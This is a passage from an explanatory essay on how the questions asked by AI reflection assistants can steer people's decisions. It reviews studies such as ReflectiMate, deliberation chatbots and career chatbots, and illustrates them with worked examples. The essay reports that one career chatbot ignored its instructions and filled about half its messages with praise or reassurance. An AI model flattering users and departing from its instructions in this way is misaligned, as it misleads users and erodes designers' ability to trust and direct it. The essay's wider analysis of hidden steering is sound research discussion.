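On each turn, the agent has a set probability of asking a scripted question about the category with the lowest coverage score. Otherwise, a language model writes a follow-up question about a thought the person has barely developed. The agent becomes less likely to pursue a thought if the person has already given short answers about it.

Nadia's lowest score is for experience, so the agent might ask what lessons from her past could help her decide. If she remembers a lonely year abroad as a student, and that memory counts as −2, her six considerations average about −0.3 and she now leans slightly towards staying. If she remembers a happy year that counts as +2, she leans slightly towards going. The agent can't predict which way her answer will count when it asks the question.

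The scoring rule measures balance among kinds of thought rather than between sides of the decision. Nadia's salary and her parents both count as external, although they favor opposite choices. Someone else could cover all three categories equally and mention only reasons to go.

The comparison agent used the same language model and had the same general aims, but it kept no scores. It was told to help people broaden and deepen their reflection and bring together "head, heart, and gut". It was also told to ask short, neutral, non-leading questions that introduced no new viewpoints.

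The researchers compared the conversations by counting three kinds of words in users' messages. Cognitive language included words about causes, insight and uncertainty. Emotional language covered positive and negative feelings. Intuitive language covered past-tense verbs and words for seeing, hearing and feeling.

People who talked to the comparison agent used clearly more cognitive language than emotional or intuitive language, while ReflectiMate's users showed no significant difference between the three. ReflectiMate's users scored 0.51 standard deviations lower than the comparison group on cognitive language, 0.35 higher on emotional language and 0.24 higher on intuitive language. They were also more likely to agree that the agent's questions had helped them integrate head, heart and gut (72 percent compared with 44 percent). The two groups were about equally likely to say the questions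 had helped them elaborate on their thoughts.

Part of this result follows almost directly from the questions. ReflectiMate's scripts included questions about people's emotions and relevant past experiences, and anyone who answers such questions will use emotional words and past-tense verbs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agenda can change what people talk about, but weaker evidence that their thinking became more balanced.

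### Neutral questions and a one-sided conversation

The researchers grouped people by the language they had used when writing alone: 73 used little of any kind, 24 used a lot of intuitive language and 31 used a lot of emotional language. More surprisingly, these different profiles became similar after people talked to the comparison agent. All three groups used more cognitive language, by 0.27 to 0.74 standard deviations. ReflectiMate's users showed no significant change in cognitive language.

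This suggests that neutral wording can't guarantee a balanced conversation. "What makes you think that?" and "What would happen next?" favour neither going abroad nor staying. But after twenty such questions, Nadia might have said a lot about what she can justify and nothing about how comfortable she felt in the office abroad. Asking for reasons had a similar effect on the women who chose posters. Someone would have to examine the whole conversation to find this kind of slant, because no single question would look biased.

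But the result doesn't show that neutral questions changed anyone's mind. The researchers didn't ask people to make a decision, so nobody knows whether the two agents would have led to different choices. Two people can use equally cognitive language and reach opposite conclusions. A cognitive word also doesn't always signal a cognitive consideration. If Nadia says that she would feel guilty because her mother would be lonely, the "because" counts as cognitive even though her concern is guilt. The experiment also had no group that kept writing alone, so some of the change might have occurred without an agent.

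Tarvirdians and colleagues also conclude that ReflectiMate preserved people's usual style of reflection while the comparison agent made everyone more alike. The figures support the first conclusion less well than the second. Intuitive language fell by 1.60 standard deviations with the comparison agent and by 1.86 with ReflectiMate among people who began with a lot of it. Emotional language fell by 1.14 with both agents among those who began with a lot of it. The researchers had selected these groups for their unusually high scores, which tend to be lower the next time, whoever asks the questions. That tendency can't explain the rise in cognitive language, which occurred with only one of the agents.

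### Reflection before a group discussion

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,173 Americans for their opinion on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Participants read a short factual summary and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes on a randomly assigned task, which was talking to an AI chatbot, writing down their reflections alone, or watching an irrelevant video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it online in a group of three, and gave a final rating.

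The chatbot had instructions to help people state their view and the main reason for it, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and understand how an opponent might reason. Once someone had given a clear reason, it was not to keep asking for more on the same side. It could ask how the policy would work step by step and raise one competing consideration, but not a series of objections. It was not to praise or criticise anyone's position, or suggest that changing one's mind was good.

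These instructions favor neither supporters nor opponents, but they still influence what people consider. By the end, everyone should have an opponent's reasoning in mind, whether or not they would have thought of it alone.

The study measured the quality of the group discussions by how well people justified their views, how respectfully they treated counterarguments and how hard they looked for common ground. Groups who had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups who had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups who had written alone. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The language model that scored the discussions had also run the reflection conversations. This calls for caution but doesn't invalidate the result, because the researchers checked the scores against another model and against human judgements of 108 messages.

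The table shows how opinions changed.

| | Talked to the chatbot | Wrote alone | Watched a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change before the discussion (points) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average size of change over the whole study (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

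More people changed their opinion after talking to the chatbot, but by the end of the study the three groups had moved equally far and, on average, in a similar direction. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people, and suggest that it gave them some of the benefit of a group discussion in advance.

That is reasonable for people who go on to a group discussion. Nadia may decide straight after talking to her assistant, so the first three rows are more relevant to her. The average can also stay the same despite a lot of influence. If equal numbers of supporters at 6 and opponents at 2 all move one point towards the middle, the average stays at 4.

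The people who wrote alone had the same three questions as the people who talked to the chatbot, so the experiment tests what a conversation adds to those questions. It doesn't test what happens when an assistant asks about different considerations. It also can't fully isolate the effect of asking, because the chatbot could supply a competing consideration that the person had never thought of.

### The same questions from a form and a chatbot

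The career programme that Nepal and colleagues examined was also part of a randomised trial. Young adults reflected on their careers over four days. Some used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and others answered nearly identical questions on an online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, the chatbot's users were less committed to their career plans afterwards and more doubtful about them. They also felt more flexible about their careers and, a month later, were exploring a wider range of options. All these differences were small.

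Both versions covered the same topics in the same order, and people wrote about 1,400 words on average in each. The list of topics can't explain the difference, but the chatbot's follow-up questions might. To investigate, Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 messages in the chatbot conversations, mostly with language models they had first checked against human coders.

The chatbot often didn't follow its instructions. In the larger study, it was told to ask "gently challenging" follow-up questions, but only 1.2 percent of its messages challenged anything, compared with 1.1 percent in the smaller study, where the instructions never mentioned challenges. In the larger study it was also told to avoid automatic approval, yet 52 percent of its messages contained praise or reassurance. Newer models may follow such instructions better. Even so, anyone who wants to know an assistant's agenda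 has to check what it actually asks, not just read its instructions. The same applies to ReflectiMate's comparison agent, which was instructed to ask neutral questions.

The form asked for each decision once, while the chatbot usually asked again if someone hesitated. In one exchange, a participant wanted to combine two ways of finding a better-paid job. The chatbot praised the idea and then asked which of the two the participant would realistically try first. People who received more requests to decide were more doubtful about their plans at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how doubtful they had been at the start.

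Pressure may not have caused the doubt, since people who can't make up their minds will get more requests to do so. Nepal and colleagues present pressure only as the best-supported explanation. They had also predicted that people who received more requests would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's opinions, but they found no clear sign of either. The link between requests and doubt was weaker and not statistically significant in the smaller study.

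Another trial suggests that people may respond to having someone, or something, waiting for an answer. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared an AI career coach with a written questionnaire on closely matched topics and with no support, among 517 people. Two weeks later, the coach's users reported more progress towards their goals than people who had no support, but not significantly more than those who filled in the questionnaire, although they did feel more accountable. This fits the idea that answers are partly performances. Nadia may tell an assistant that she will accept the job by Friday and then feel bound to do it, even if the conversation brought no new considerations to mind.

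Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether an assistant has helped them draw on more of what they think. *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of an assistant called StanceLab, in which six people discussed issues and then wrote a short statement of their views. Confidence rose in seven of the nine sessions with ratings before and after, and fell in none. People could have become more confident because they had considered more, or because they had rehearsed one side. One participant, who was thinking about whether a student community should shrink, valued being asked whether its size was the real problem. A question like that may do more than remind someone of a consideration, because it can change what they think they are deciding.

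### The experiment that is missing

A limited search found no experiment that randomly varies which considerations an assistant asks about and then measures the user's view. The trials of group discussion and career reflection kept the main questions the same and changed who or what asked them. ReflectiMate and its comparison agent followed different agendas, but the researchers measured language rather than views.

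The closest result comes from *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), in which people interacted with language models built around different moral principles. Compared with a control group, people whose model followed duty-based principles shifted towards duty-based judgements by 0.77 standard deviations. People whose model was utilitarian, judging actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare, shifted towards utilitarian judgements by 0.67. These effects are large, but they may come from the models' arguments as well as their questions.

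Studies of deliberate persuasion have the same limitation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), models instructed to persuade people moved political opinions 41 to 52 percent more through conversation than through a single written message. Because those models argued for a conclusion, we can infer little about how much they could move opinions by only asking questions.

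A direct test could begin like the one for separating a reminder from a hint, by asking people who are deciding whether to move away for work to list and rate their reasons. This time they would do so over several days, and would also say whether each reason favours moving or staying and how strongly they lean towards moving.

The researchers would then randomly assign people to an assistant that asks mainly about money and career or one that asks mainly about family and friends. Both would use equally neutral wording, and neither would give facts, praise or advice. Half of each group would answer five questions and the other half twenty. Afterwards, everyone would list the reasons on their mind and say again how strongly they leaned towards moving. A few months later, the researchers would ask what people had done. This matters because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take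 political actions* (2026) found that the strategies that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour.

Comparing the two groups' average views wouldn't be enough, because questions about money should make Nadia more eager to go but have the opposite effect on someone whose new job would pay less. The researchers should use each person's original list to predict which way the questions would shift their view, then measure how far it moved in that direction.

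The researchers could also show a random half of the participants a note saying which subjects the assistant would focus on and which it would leave out. If the note greatly reduced the effect, that would support the view that visible steering is more acceptable than hidden steering. If participants' opinions shifted just as much with the note, disclosure would offer them little protection.

Comparing five questions with twenty would test whether more questioning corrects an assistant's influence. If the longer conversations brought up more of the reasons on people's original lists, including those the assistant hadn't asked about, the two groups' views should move closer to what those lists implied. If the questions slanted recall, as the neighbour's did in Omar's case, the gap between the groups should widen. Suppose the agenda moved people by 0.2 standard deviations after five questions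 and by 0.4 after twenty. To detect that difference, the researchers would again need about 3,100 people, or about 1,600 if views before and after the conversation correlated at 0.7 and the analysis adjusted for the earlier views.

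## Who decides what a representative set of considerations is

Omar held ten considerations about closing the town centre to cars, and his neighbour slanted his thoughts away from the overall balance of those ten. Calling this a slant assumes that a good conversation would have reflected that balance. But a designer who wants an assistant to cover a representative set of considerations could mean several other things by "representative", and these meanings can lead the same person to different conclusions.

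### Five standards for one decision

Nadia's five reasons have the same values as before (salary +3, boredom +2, language +1, parents and partner −3 each). If her answer should represent the reasons she now has, each counts once. If it should represent what she would recall over many occasions, each counts as often as it comes to mind. Suppose a friend asks about the job at twenty random moments over a few months and notes which reason Nadia is thinking of. She spends much of her time at work, so her boredom comes to mind eight times, the salary and her parents four times each, and the language and her partner twice each.

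An equal hearing gives both sides the same weight, however many reasons each has. A set of all relevant considerations would include some that Nadia doesn't know about. For example, her new employer lets staff work from their home country one week in four, which she would count as +3 if she knew. Nadia may also have priorities that her passing thoughts don't reflect. She says that over the next few years her family matters more to her than her career, so her parents and her partner should count double.

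| What the answer should represent | How Nadia's reasons count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her present store | All five, once each | 0 |
| Her recall over many occasions | Each as often as it comes to mind | 0.6 |
| An equal hearing | The average for each side, counted equally | −0.5 |
| All relevant considerations | All five, plus the week at home | 0.5 |
| Her own priorities | All five, with parents and partner counting double | −0.9 |

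Two of these standards leave Nadia leaning towards going, two leave her leaning towards staying, and one leaves her undecided, though nobody has misled her under any of them.

Spreading questions over several days moves Nadia's average towards 0.6 rather than 0. A pollster who wants to predict what she will usually say should aim for 0.6. It is less clear whether she should base her decision on that figure, since she thinks of her boredom so often partly because she is sitting in the office. But how often she is bored is a fact about her life, and she may want it to count.

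An equal hearing suits someone whose store is lopsided because she has received messages from only one side, but not someone whose store is lopsided because one side has the better case. Suppose Nadia's colleague Leila has nine reasons to take a similar job, each worth +2, and one reason to stay, worth −1. Her store averages 1.7, but an equal hearing gives 0.5. An assistant that asked her five questions about each side would have to press her for objections she doesn't have, and it would misrepresent her if it then described her as torn. Someone also has to decide what the sides are. Nadia could ask to go for a single year, but a list of reasons for going and staying leaves out that option.

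Nadia can't recall the week at home, because she never learned about it. An assistant would have to tell her, but nobody can collect every relevant consideration, and the answer depends on where the search stops. If Nadia also learns that the clinic in her parents' town is about to close (−2), her average falls from 0.5 to about 0.1.

Nadia's own priorities could determine which considerations count as representative, since the decision is hers. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) starts from the idea that people can't know what they want in every situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. On this view, Nadia should work out what she thinks of the job from what she cares about in general. But the assistant can learn what she cares about only by asking, and her answer is a sample too. She might put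 her family first on Sunday evening and her career first on Monday. Averaging several answers would give a steadier picture, as it did for Ansolabehere and colleagues, but the assistant would have to ask her more than once.

### What people leave off their own lists

One might expect Nadia to remember at least her most important reasons without help. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) quotes a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin wrote that hard decisions are hard chiefly because "all the reasons pro and con are not present to the mind" together. Bond and colleagues tested how much people miss.

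In one study, researchers asked 84 American business students to imagine choosing a business school again and to list every objective that mattered to them. The students then saw a printed list of 28 possible objectives, such as the school's location and the choice of optional courses. They ticked the relevant ones, marked any that matched their own list, and ranked the ten most important. The results come from the 62 students who followed the instructions.

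On average, students listed 7.4 objectives themselves but ticked 13.6 on the printed list, including 7.6 they had not listed. Seventy-one percent had left out at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10 percent had left out the most important one.

The students may not have tried very hard. The task took about 15 minutes, they had already chosen a school in real life, and the only payment was a five-dollar donation to charity. It is also easy to agree that something like "personal growth potential" is relevant once someone else has mentioned it, so we can't tell from a tick whether a student had forgotten an objective or had never held it. Still, Bond and colleagues found large omissions in two further studies, one with students who were choosing a summer internship at the time.

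If Nadia is like these students, an assistant that asks only open questions will miss some of what she already cares about. A checklist would help, but someone has to write it. In this experiment, the researchers wrote it by brainstorming and talking to former students. Students could add their own objectives, but an objective that neither they nor the researchers had thought of would not have appeared.

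### Letting the user see the steering

An assistant could show Nadia how the conversation has gone and let her choose what comes next, instead of choosing a standard for her. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians and colleagues tried this with 62 people who were deciding, for example, whether to start a new job, move to another city or get a pet.

ReflectiMate is an agent that normally steers people towards whichever kind of thought they have covered least. A modified version paused whenever it was about to change direction, and a side panel described the imbalance it had found. The panel also displayed questions about whether the person recognised the pattern, why it might have arisen, and what they would like to explore next. It never showed which direction the agent would have taken. The agent paused in this way 232 times.

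People chose the agent's default in 45.3 percent of these moments. When they continued the conversation, 74.4 percent of their choices moved away from the kind of thought that had dominated it. Tarvirdians and colleagues take this as evidence that people will broaden their thinking without an agent deciding for them.

The second figure is only slightly higher than chance would predict. ReflectiMate sorts thoughts into three categories, so if all three were on offer, a person choosing at random would move away from the dominant one about 67 percent of the time. The same person would pick the agent's default about 33 percent of the time. People actually picked it in about 49 percent of the choices that continued the conversation, which is clearly more often than chance. The panel may also have worked as a hint, since someone who reads that most of her thoughts concern feelings may infer that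 she ought to think about something else.

The explanations people gave are more informative than the choices.

| How people explained the imbalance | Share of moments |
|---|---|
| They had deliberately focused on what mattered | 27.6% |
| A personal tendency, such as reasoning away bad feelings | 19.8% |
| An emotion, such as guilt | 13.8% |
| The nature of the decision | 11.2% |
| Their usual way of thinking | 8.6% |
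| No reason they could name | 6.9% |
| The conversation itself | 6.5% |
| They disputed the pattern | 3.9% |
| They talked about the decision without explaining the pattern | 1.7% |

Someone who deliberately focuses on what matters most to her has an imbalance to correct if the standard is equal coverage, but not if it is her own priorities. The agent can't tell her apart from someone who is avoiding a painful subject. In 19 moments, thoughts about feelings and values were ahead by roughly the same margin, so the agent would have treated all 19 alike, even though the explanations for them fell into eight of the nine categories.

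What people wanted next also varied with how they explained their focus. When feelings and values dominated, 52 percent of those who blamed a personal tendency chose to turn to practical matters and other people. Among those who called the focus deliberate, 44 percent chose to stay with feelings and values. But people didn't always want a deliberate focus to continue. They chose the agent's default in 33 of the 64 moments they explained this way, perhaps because they had finished with the subject they cared about most.

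Of the 6.5 percent who pointed to the conversation itself, one wrote that "it's just the way the conversation has flowed". If the agent's earlier questions produced the imbalance, the panel presented the agent's agenda as a habit of the user's.

People may have invented these explanations when asked, as the women who analysed their reasons for liking posters may have done. A single researcher sorted the answers into categories, and four language models that repeated the work agreed with that researcher only moderately (0.42 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Tarvirdians and colleagues also had no comparison group whose agent steered silently. Visible steering is easier to refuse than hidden steering, but they didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision, so we don't know from this study whether Nadia would choose more wisely with it.

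### Building a preference well

A standard such as the present store assumes that Nadia has an opinion before the conversation, which can be measured well or badly. Some decision researchers doubt this because they think people construct many of their preferences while answering. If so, there may be no earlier answer for Nadia's sample to match.

In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) developed this view in response to a practical problem. When a company pollutes a lake, an American court may need to put a price on the damage. Economists often asked people in surveys how much they would pay to prevent or repair such harm. Gregory and colleagues argued that most people have strong feelings about lakes but no price in mind for them.

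Gregory and colleagues' most striking evidence is a 1979 experiment in which people compared the social cost of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group judged a death caused by alcohol to be 0.91 times as serious as the standard, and the second group 0.89 times. Those ratios imply a cost of $910,000 in the first group and $8,900 in the second. Yet the groups closely agreed about which deaths were worse, with a correlation of 0.94 across all the causes. People apparently had firm views about the order of the deaths but none about their dollar cost, although Gregory and colleagues allow that other explanations are possible.

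Nadia, similarly, may know that her parents matter more to her than learning a language, and still have no view of the job until somebody asks. If so, the person asking has a different task, which Gregory and colleagues compare to an architect putting up a sound building rather than an archaeologist uncovering an old one.

They propose a procedure from decision analysis, a set of formal methods for choosing between options with several competing aims. For a polluted lake, the analyst would:

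1. Ask scientists what the pollution did, and ask groups of affected people which of those effects matter and why.
2. Have each group score every effect from 0 to 100, and say how much a full change on one scale matters compared with a full change on another.
3. Combine the scores into a total and convert it into dollars, using effects with a known price, such as the loss of a ton of fish.
4. Change the scores and weights to see which ones make most difference to the total.

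The analyst checks the weights for consistency. Suppose Nadia says her parents count twice as much as the salary, and the salary four times as much as the language. Her parents should then count eight times as much as the language. If she says they count only three times as much, at least one of her three judgements is wrong. The check doesn't favour going or staying, and Nadia decides which judgement to revise.

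The procedure also separates facts from values. Residents don't need to understand the chemistry of the lake to say how much they mind dead fish on the beach. Nadia could ask the employer how often she'd be able to work from home, then decide for herself how much that matters.

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extend the comparison with architecture. They call for a "building code", guidelines that would reduce common faults in how people construct preferences. They warn, in a passage that Bond and colleagues quote, that people may try to solve the wrong problem, with options or objectives they wouldn't consider the most important on reflection. Payne and colleagues also argue that the code should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. An interviewer who wants to predict what Nadia will tell her manager on Monday should want to know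 what will be on her mind then, including the tedious meeting. If the interviewer is instead helping her make a decision she can live with, they might try to keep the meeting from dominating it.

### Who writes the code

If questions help to create preferences, whoever writes the building code for those questions has some control over what people will prefer. Calling the process architecture strengthens this worry, because an architect has far more say over a building than an archaeologist has over a ruin.

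The lake procedure is an example. Gregory and colleagues suspect that people would ask for much more money if a company they detested had carelessly caused the damage than if nature had. The relevant American law didn't count blame in valuing the damage, so they want a method that can leave it out. A court can justify that exclusion by statute, but no statute determines which of Nadia's reasons are irrelevant. An assistant that ignored her wish to prove a former boss wrong would be making a moral judgement on her behalf.

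Gregory and colleagues have two answers to the worry about control. First, the people affected by the damage draw up the list of what matters, whereas in an ordinary survey the experts who write the questionnaire do. They suggest using three to ten groups of three to seven people, chosen to cover a wide range of views. One group might come from an environmental organisation and another from the local Chamber of Commerce. Second, their method leaves a full record that anyone can examine, though they concede that it affects people's values, like every other method of asking about them.

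These answers reduce the analyst's power but don't remove it. The analyst still chooses which groups to invite. If the groups arrive at different totals, the analyst may also ask whether they would accept small changes that bring them closer, which puts some pressure on them to agree. As far as Gregory and colleagues knew when they wrote, nobody had used the full procedure to price environmental damage, so they couldn't say how much these influences mattered in practice.

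The answers are also weaker for a private decision. Nadia can draw up her own list, but no rival group will notice what she has left out, and the business students missed many objectives that they later ranked highly. If a designer supplies a checklist to fill the gaps, the way it divides the subject can bias the result. For example, if it lists salary, tax and pension separately but has only one entry for family, and Nadia weights every entry equally, money counts three times as much as family. The consistency check could catch this if she compares money as a whole with family as a whole.

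The objection therefore refutes the claim that a building code is neutral, but it doesn't give us a reason to do without one. An assistant with no published code still has an agenda, and publishing the code at least lets outsiders complain that family has only one entry. Users can also change the list themselves before they answer, which the residents in a pollution case can't easily do.

### What different designs are good for

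A designer who accepts that no agenda is neutral still has to set one. The table lists six common suggestions and the standard each mainly serves.

| Design | Standard it mainly serves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reflection first | Present store | People leave out a lot |
| Open prompts | Present store | They favour what is easy to recall and put into words |
| Varied order | Equal hearing | Each person has to answer more than once |
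| Sessions on separate days | Recall over many occasions | Delay, and more effort |
| Visible coverage | Equal hearing for each topic | The display implies that balance is the goal |
| User choice of topic | Own priorities | People can't choose what they have forgotten |

Asking Nadia to write down her reasons before the assistant says anything gives her a record that its questions haven't influenced. She can later check which of those reasons have dropped out of the conversation. People who work with AI seem to favour something similar. *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (Schulz and Speck, 2026) reports three interviews in which experts said that users should decide what they want from an AI system before they start. These are a few opinions rather than a test. Nadia should write down her reasons without a verdict, since stating a verdict early and often may harden it.

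Her first list will probably be incomplete, and she may not realise it. Most of the 40 participants in Tarvirdians and colleagues' *Reflection Before Action* welcomed the idea of help with their reflections, but their comments rarely acknowledged that what they had written might be narrow. An open prompt such as "What else matters to you here?" can extend the list without suggesting a subject. It may still miss a feeling she can't explain, such as how comfortable she was in the foreign office. The assistant could ask what she noticed or felt there, but it would then be choosing a subject.

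Varying the order of questions is easy and works well in a survey of a thousand people. If half of them discuss benefits first and the other half discuss costs first, the effects of order roughly cancel out in the average. But if Nadia has only one conversation, tossing a coin to choose the order only decides which way her answer will lean. To cancel out the effect, she would have to answer in both orders and combine her lists.

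Sessions held on separate days are still biased if they always happen in the same place. Someone who talks to an assistant during her lunch break will keep thinking about work. Nadia could hold one session at the office, one at home and one after visiting her parents, and not look at her earlier conclusions until the end. This is little use if the employer wants an answer tomorrow, and it is far too much effort for choosing a phone.

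Showing users what the conversation has covered makes the agenda easier to challenge, but they see only the designer's categories. ReflectiMate puts Nadia's salary and her parents in one category, so a display of its scores could look the same whether she talked about both or only about money. Letting her rename, split or delete categories would give her some of the control that Gregory and colleagues wanted to give local residents. The display could also show how many questions the assistant had asked about each subject, so that she can tell whether one came up often because of its questions.

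If Nadia chooses every topic, the assistant can't push its own agenda very far. But she may avoid whatever she finds painful, and Tarvirdians and colleagues warn that agents that simply follow users' preferences may reinforce the users' blind spots. As a reasonable compromise, the assistant could mention a neglected subject once, explain why, and accept her answer if she says she left it out on purpose.

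Nadia would not learn about the week at home from any of the six designs. For that, the assistant needs a source of facts, or at least a question such as "What have you not yet asked the employer?" It should keep those facts separate from her own reasons and show where they came from, because whoever selects the facts can slant the answer even if they are all true.

How much the user's priorities should prevail may also depend on who has to live with the result. Nadia and her partner will bear most of the consequences of her move, so there is a strong case for letting her decide that her family matters more than an even spread of topics. Omar's opinion is about closing the town centre, which would affect shopkeepers, bus passengers and people who can't walk far. He may sincerely give none of them much weight, but an assistant has more justification for interrupting him to ask how the plan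 would affect them.
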